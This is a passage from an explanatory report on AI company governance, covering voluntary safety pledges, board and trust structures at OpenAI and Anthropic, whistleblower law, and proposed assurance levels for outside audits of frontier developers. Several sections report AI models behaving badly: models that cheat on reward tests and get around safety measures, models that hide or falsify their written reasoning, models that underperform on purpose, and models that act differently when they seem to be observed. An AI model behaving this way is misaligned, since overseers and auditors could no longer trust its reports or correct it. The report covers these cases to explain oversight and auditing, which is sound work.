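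Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The published frameworks support the claim of erosion, but only internal test results could show whether any company loosened a pledge because one of its own models was about to trigger it.

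Companies have withdrawn older principles too. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Some limits remain, such as Anthropic's on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People disagree about whether AI companies should work with armed forces, and a company may have good reasons to change its mind. But anyone who had chosen a supplier because of its ban would have had no say in the reversal.

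### The Paris Call

The latest international promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral signed five months after the index found that the company had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

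Government websites give different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian text does not.

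Developers who sign commit to disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks. They also commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which focused on public releases. Governments and companies together promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

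The commitments on outside testing are much more cautiously worded. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside evaluation today could claim that refusing it was consistent with its existing practice. The signatories also "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, but they do not commit to report anything in particular.

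The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement. The declaration also sets no deadlines for the common framework, the published results or the shutdown mechanisms.

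### What makes a promise checkable

Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations to governments that seek voluntary commitments, and the later record supports them.

A promise should specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protecting children", one of the White House phrases, is as open to interpretation as "transparency". A company could stop its model from producing abusive images, let young children use it unsupervised, and still claim success. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check, so METR could name the companies that hadn't kept it. But the frameworks themselves can be vague. Reviewers for the index complained that the danger thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't tell what test result would oblige a company to act.

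Commitments should also make clear who has to act. The White House asked companies for strong protection of model weights, though most of them did not develop models. A 2024 set of White House commitments on sexual abuse imagery was better because it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their different platforms. The Paris Call assigns its common evaluation framework to "policy makers, researchers and developers" collectively, so each group can blame the other two if the framework never appears.

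Companies should also have a deadline for publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they did about each commitment and whether it changed their earlier practice. Such reports would have given the researchers much of the information they spent their time searching for. They would also have removed the most common excuse for a score of zero, that the company never promised to publish anything.

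Suppose the Paris Call had required each developer that signed to publish the name of its outside evaluator, the dates on which the evaluator had access to the model, and a list of what the evaluator was not allowed to test. The first disclosure would be due by 1 March 2027, and later ones within 30 days of each release. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then check in an afternoon whether each supplier had used an outside evaluator, though not whether the evaluator had done a good job.

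Companies have a reason to avoid wording like this, because it is easier to catch them breaking a precise promise. Anthropic's original pledge on pausing was specific, so critics could describe exactly what the company gave up. A company that has never published a framework has no pledge to weaken, so ratings that penalise a retreat more heavily than silence would reward the companies that promised least. The index partly avoids this, since it gave Anthropic's framework a B- and failed DeepSeek and Mistral, which had none.

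## What can boards, safety teams and employees do from inside?

Directors and staff can see information that outsiders have to ask for. An engineer may know months before a launch that a model has failed a safety test, and a board can order the chief executive to hold the model back. But the company pays these people, and many own its shares, so they are less independent than an outside auditor or a regulator.

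### Builders, risk teams and internal auditors

Banks and other large companies commonly divide internal control among three groups, an arrangement auditors call the three lines model. The people who build and sell a product manage its risks day to day. A separate risk team sets limits, runs its own checks and challenges the builders. Internal auditors examine whether both groups followed the company's rules, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they audit.

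At a frontier developer, the builders train the model and turn it into products. The risk team decides which dangerous abilities to test for and whether a result crosses a threshold in the safety framework. An internal auditor might discover that the risk team approved a launch before the tests were complete.

| Group | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Nearly everything about the model, often before anyone else | Their own work, if managers accept the delay |
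| Risk team | Its own test results, and whatever it has the right to demand from the builders | A launch, but only if the company has given it a veto |
| Internal audit | Both groups' records, usually after the event | Nothing directly, but it can take a failure to the board |
| Board | What executives, auditors and committees report to it | Any launch, and the chief executive's employment |

AI companies can easily blur these roles. A safety researcher who helps train a model understands it well, but is checking their own work when they later assess its risks. And if the head of the risk team reports to the executive whose launch is at stake, bad news may never reach the board. The ethics suppression Frimpong describes could happen in this way.

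### How engineers respond to compliance work

All of these checks depend on records that engineers have to keep. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested whether developers would take the EU AI Act's requirements more seriously if they helped decide how to meet them. They ran the study at a startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. The company makes training and support software for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products were not high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare for stricter duties.

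The researchers condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them. Working in small groups, they noted what the company already did and proposed ways to meet each requirement. The whole team then placed the proposals on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers surveyed the participants before and after, and followed the work for eight weeks.

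The team readily accepted requirements that helped users or developers. Engineers already wanted better logs to trace the errors customers reported, and one monitoring tool met both that need and the Act's requirement. Users were already told that they were dealing with AI, so meeting that requirement took only an audit and some documentation. But the team rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, and developers said documentation had "negligible" value apart from compliance.

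Some participants left with a better opinion of governance. One wrote that it now seemed "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources.

This was one workshop at a small company, run by a colleague of the participants and with no comparison group, so it can't show that the change in attitude would last or that the method would work among thousands of staff. Even so, the team placed the least value on the records that an internal auditor or a regulator would need most, so a company probably can't rely on engineers' goodwill to produce them.

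### Google's council and OpenAI's board

Two earlier failures show that an oversight body can have a formal position but little power. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council could only advise, and Google could abolish it at will. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

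OpenAI's board had far more power. The company began as a non-profit, and in November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

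The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. It gave little public explanation, so employees had few reasons to take its side. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety.

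The committee gained a firmer basis in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and the committee is part of the foundation's board. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety questions, the directors must consider the corporation's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

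This is stronger than a voluntary commitment, because OpenAI would have to go back to the attorneys general to change it. OpenAI could ask to modify the agreement, and a sceptic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if it did so because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

The foundation also had limited independence from the business at the time of the reorganisation, when every member of its board except Kolter sat on the corporation's board. Outsiders can't judge a veto without knowing when the committee has used it. If the committee has never stopped a launch, every model may have been safe enough, or the committee may have been reluctant to object.

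### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. The trust has five trustee positions, and Anthropic designed it to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

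The trustees also choose their own successors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they elect them by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms they can renew without limit. So neither the company's managers nor anyone who represents the public picks the trustees.

As of late October 2026, Anthropic's trust had four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want an executive job at the company has a reason to stay on good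 terms with its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar was a lenient trustee.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove its own directors but has no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but its main power, over directors, is less direct than that suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis of the charter by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports that the company also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who objected would presumably have had to act through the directors they had elected.

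Anthropic's safety framework gave the trust a similarly indirect role in releases. Under the May 2025 version, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then informed the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the framework.

The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust had still not filled the seat in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted management's side on their own.

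Most of the trust's publicly known uses of its powers have been appointments. It has elected several directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but these appointments don't show whether the trustees would remove a director over a dangerous launch.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats, although Zinner notes that one now carries an additional approval requirement. The election of the other three directors changed more. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two and investors with a special class of shares elected one. Now a single share, held by a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote for all three.

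Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote with other holders of the same class. Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, hold shares with no general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the founders' control. If most of them can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. They lose those votes once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

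This arrangement makes it equally hard for investors to force a launch or to prevent one. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so the people running the company also have great influence over who sits on its board.

It is less clear whether the trust can survive a serious dispute with them. Before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time. After reading the new filing, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, managers with enough staff support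 could override the body meant to check them.

Voting control also doesn't remove commercial pressure. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing, and it would owe that money even if the board delayed a model. But Zinner also reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales. The board could therefore afford a delay, at least in the short term.

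### Employees as a check on the company

Some critics would give employees power over decisions rather than just a right to complain. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes adding a second chamber, elected by the staff, alongside the board. The two chambers would jointly choose top management, and the staff's chamber could veto major strategic decisions. Ferreras argues that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, and that the people building it learn about its dangers early.

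OpenAI's crisis in 2023 raises a doubt about this proposal. Its employees used something close to a veto to restore the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Employees who own shares may want a fast launch as much as any investor does. An elected chamber could still behave differently, because its members would have time and information to consider a particular release. OpenAI's staff had only a few days to choose between their chief executive and a board that had said very little about why it dismissed him.

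Employees can also warn people outside the company, but their contracts may discourage this. In a 2024 open letter that Ferreras cites, AI workers complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. The company dropped that condition in May 2024, after news of it became public.

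California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, restricts such agreements and forbids retaliation. It protects a qualifying employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's other requirements. The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and report disclosures to officers and directors every quarter.

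However, the law covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The definition may exclude an engineer who discovers a danger while working on an unrelated product, or a contractor who tests models for the company. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a legal violation, but a company can develop a dangerous model without breaking the law.

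The threshold for harm is also high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A worker who knew that a hospital's chatbot was giving a few patients dangerous advice could not rely on that part of the law. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. The European Union's broader whistleblower rules cover contractors and former workers, and in some circumstances they protect people who make their concerns public.

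There is no official count yet of whistleblower reports under SB 53 in 2026. The attorney general must publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

Insiders have also taken their concerns to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

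The sources gave technical reasons for their concern. Developers train models partly by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

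Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

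The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. The report includes no test results that would let an outsider judge how hard the models were to control. But senior figures have expressed similar worries under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models act as their developers intend, publicly quoted an essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. So leaders and worried employees may agree about the danger but disagree about what the company should give up to avoid it.

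Some insiders want the companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. That would deny the models to criminals, but it would not prevent every accident. Mills reports that unreleased models caused the Hugging Face breach. Customers and independent researchers would also never see how the models behaved. Unless a company let outside evaluators in, only its own staff could report a problem, and SB 53 would protect only some of them.

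## How would an outside audit of an AI developer work?

Outside testers already examine some AI models before release, and an audit would also examine the company that built them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how this could work. An auditor would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would do both using information that the company does not publish.

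Financial auditing is the closest model. A company prepares its accounts, and an auditor checks both the accounts and the internal controls behind them. For an AI developer, the accounts would correspond to the system card, a report that developers publish about a new model, and the controls would correspond to its safety and security measures.

The paper is a proposal, and its costs and dates are rough estimates. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, so they have a stake in the demand for audits.

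### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose an outside team spends three weeks trying to make the hospital's chatbot give dangerous advice, and fails. That result could be correct and still give a misleading picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole, and they describe four ways it can happen.

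The audit team may have tested only the developer's best-behaved product. A frontier developer runs many models at once, including unreleased research models, versions with different safeguards for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells.

The product can also change while the model stays the same. A chatbot behaves differently if the developer loosens a filter, rewrites the model's standing instructions or connects it to a new tool.

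A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may still contribute to harm as part of a larger program that carries out a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

Finally, a developer with good safeguards on its product may still protect its trade secrets badly. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters that the team had tested, and at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

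Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to look at a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware matters because training a large model takes many chips. If a company can't account for how it used some of them, it may keep poor records or have trained a model it hasn't disclosed. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff follow the written procedure when a launch is late.

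The proposal covers AI developers, not the businesses that deploy their models. For example, a favorable audit of a developer would not show that a hospital using its model had set up its chatbot properly.

### The risks an auditor would examine

The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model for fraud or a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, such as a model permanently deleting important files
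- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customers' data
- harmful effects of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car accidents, and those that did not cause very significant harm.

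Existing rules are narrower. According to the paper, developers' own policies fully cover only information security. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, leave out the fourth category altogether, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those two laws would have no reason to ask whether lonely users were becoming dependent on a company's chatbot.

The proposal leaves out gradual changes that are hard to trace to one company, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It also does not treat discrimination as a separate category, so an auditor could cover every category on the list and pay little attention to fairness.

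### What an auditor would need to see

With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model questions and study its answers, much as a customer can. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model produced an answer, such as the reasoning it wrote before answering. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal calculations.

Auditors may need evidence from outside the model, such as training data, records of how the company used its chips, incident reports, minutes of meetings and earlier risk assessments. They may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, to see how much damage the model could do if the safeguards failed.

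Documents alone are a poor guide to what a company does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. For example, an engineer could explain in ten minutes which of a company's 40 safety procedures staff ignore.

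Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Other industries deal with this by having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, or by letting only a few of them see the most sensitive material. Software can also let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

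If a developer refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a developer could improve its results by withholding the worst evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so readers can tell a quick review from a deep investigation.

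| Level | Time and estimated cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that this system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results hold up when the auditor repeats the tests, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
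| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

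At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it trained and protects the model. The auditor runs tests, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. In some other industries, this would not count as an audit. Yet it was the best anyone had achieved when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

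A level 2 auditor would rely mainly on evidence gathered directly. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 19 of 20 tests of whether it could help make a biological weapon. A level 1 auditor could run other tests on the same model. A level 2 auditor could also repeat some of the original 20, check whether staff had left out unfavourable results, and look for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. The auditor would also confirm that customers were using the model that was tested.

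Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditor. They are not yet feasible because researchers still have to develop much of the technology and make it work across a whole company. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would also hide the paperwork, so the auditor would have to track the chips. That requires reliable records of all the computing a company does, with mathematical proof of which training run produced which model. Level 4 also needs logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and chips that can prove what software they are running. Inspectors would arrive at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering.

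The highest levels would need new institutions as well. At level 3, an oversight body would inspect the audits, and someone other than the developer would pay for them. Level 4 would probably involve governments. It resembles the checks countries use to enforce arms-control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggested it might one day support an AI agreement between the United States and China. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, given heavy investment, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

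For now they recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic does.

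### How an audit stays up to date

A developer may update a model several times while an auditor is writing the report. Repeating the whole audit after every update would be slow and wasteful, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different speeds.

Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, including the model's behaviour and settings, and alert the auditors when they moved outside agreed limits.

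Each finding would state the conditions it depended on. If one of them no longer held, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor had looked again. Aviation rules similarly require a company to seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

Suppose a developer sells hospitals a chatbot designed to recognise medical emergencies. In March, an auditor sends it 1,000 messages describing emergencies, and it responds to 998 of them by directing the sender to the emergency line. The auditor publishes that result and states that it holds only while the developer keeps the same model, keeps the emergency filter at the same setting, and does not let the chatbot book appointments by itself.

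In June the developer switches to a cheaper model and lets it book appointments. Monitoring software detects a change in the chatbot's answers, and the March finding lapses that day, so the hospital knows it can no longer rely on it. When the auditor repeats the test, the new version directs 969 of the 1,000 senders to the emergency line and offers the other 31 an appointment. The developer may have thought of the update as a way to save money, but failures have risen from 2 in 1,000 to 31.

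The auditor's annual finding on governance does not depend on the model, so it would not lapse automatically. But the auditor would want to know who approved the June update. If the company's rules required a safety review and nobody carried one out, the governance finding would need to change as well.

The hardest part is deciding which changes should cancel an audit finding. If every new button in the chat window did, hospitals would soon ignore the warnings, but an auditor who waited for a new model might miss a loosened filter. Financial auditors have accepted ways to judge whether an error is large enough to matter. AI auditors do not yet agree on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

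### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Current practice falls well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks before, and some had only days. Evaluators almost never saw training data, a model's internal workings or even basic documents about how the developer had trained it.

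In the best pilots, METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, also received some combination of confidential documents, models' written reasoning, model versions with fewer safeguards and private assurances from the company. The paper reports only one known staff interview in all of these pilots. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have also had deeper access than most private evaluators.

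Even limited access could be unreliable. Developers sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their computers were busy. Some capped the number of questions so tightly that evaluators struggled to finish. Companies also often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, and a model that has trained on a test may later pass it without being any safer.

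Readers often learned little about how outside evaluators had reached their results. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testing without explaining the method. Google DeepMind often reported that outsiders had tested its models but did not name the testers, so readers could not ask them what they had been unable to check.

In a September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove material that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

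Chiodo called Amodei's view of what was needed "extremely naive". He feared that evaluators who worked beside the staff would befriend them, and he objected to the company keeping any right to redact. But some redaction is hard to avoid, since a report that described a security flaw in full would help attackers. One compromise, which Brundage and colleagues favour, is to give the board the full report and publish a shorter version.

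### Whether the methods can keep pace

Better access would not help much if a model behaved differently for the auditor. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that frontier models respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

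The effects were small on average, so they don't make existing tests worthless. Krywko reported that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but that newer ones no longer do. This trend is more worrying, because an auditor who reads the reasoning may find no sign that the model has adjusted its behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

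Chiodo suggests sampling how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being checked. An auditor could, for instance, examine a random selection of the chatbot's real conversations with patients, provided the hospital could protect the patients' privacy. Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they have appeared in use. Auditors would probably need both artificial tests, to look for dangers that nobody has met yet, and real conversations, to show whether the tests resemble ordinary use.

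The tests themselves also have weaknesses. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not prove that it can't, because a tester who asked more skilfully or had more time might have succeeded. This is why the table's example of a level 1 conclusion mentions the three weeks.

Finding enough qualified people is also difficult. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in that role. Few organisations could supply such a team alone. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and to take responsibility for the whole report.

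### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 have all promised to hire an outside auditor. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

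1. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and will stop models from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are working.
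4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from these teams and auditors, and will make sure the company acts on them.

The accord gave no dates for these steps. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
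|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to keep watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

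The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but the promises remain voluntary. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. The promise about boards is especially weak because companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

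Stan points out that the audit itself has no deadline. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had tested anything. The auditor might also start work a month before the company had minimum standards to audit against, though that would give the auditor time to plan and ask for access.

The accord does not specify an assurance level either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the assurance levels support the point. If two developers each hired an external auditor, one could give its auditor three weeks of black-box access to a single product, which might not reach level 1, while the other could open its records and staff to its auditor for six months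 and reach level 2.

Press accounts differ on what the auditor is supposed to assess. Mascellino and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the auditor would assess whether the company's controls work, which would require looking inside the company. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditor would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which an evaluator could try to do by testing only the models.

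If auditors examine the controls across a whole company, the accord could lead to something close to level 2. Such an audit would take months, so the board committees could not have a full report by the end of January unless the work had started well before the December deadline. None of the five dated promises requires a company to publish the report, disclose how much the auditor was allowed to see, or repeat the audit after the model changes. A hospital might learn in January that its supplier had hired an auditor but still not know whether anyone had tested the chatbot its patients use.

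## Who would choose, pay and check the auditors?

In most industries, the company under audit chooses the auditor, negotiates the contract and pays. An auditor who reports bad news may therefore lose a client. The six companies that signed the White House accord can also choose their own auditors. The largest precedent for what can go wrong comes from accounting.

### What happened at Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, for 16 years. It also sold Enron consulting and other services, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from the other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. They knew its accounting was aggressive but also noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

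That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it went bankrupt the next month. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

The fees Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, gave the firm's partners a reason to accept doubtful accounting without a bribe. Some of the Enron executives whose work the partners checked were also their former colleagues.

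Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, and makes independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The partner in charge must change every five years. If an auditor takes a senior finance job at a client without a one-year cooling-off period, the firm loses the right to audit that client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

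But the audited company still pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing had turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. The crisis came six years after the Act passed, so the new rules evidently did not remove the problem.

### Protecting an AI auditor's independence

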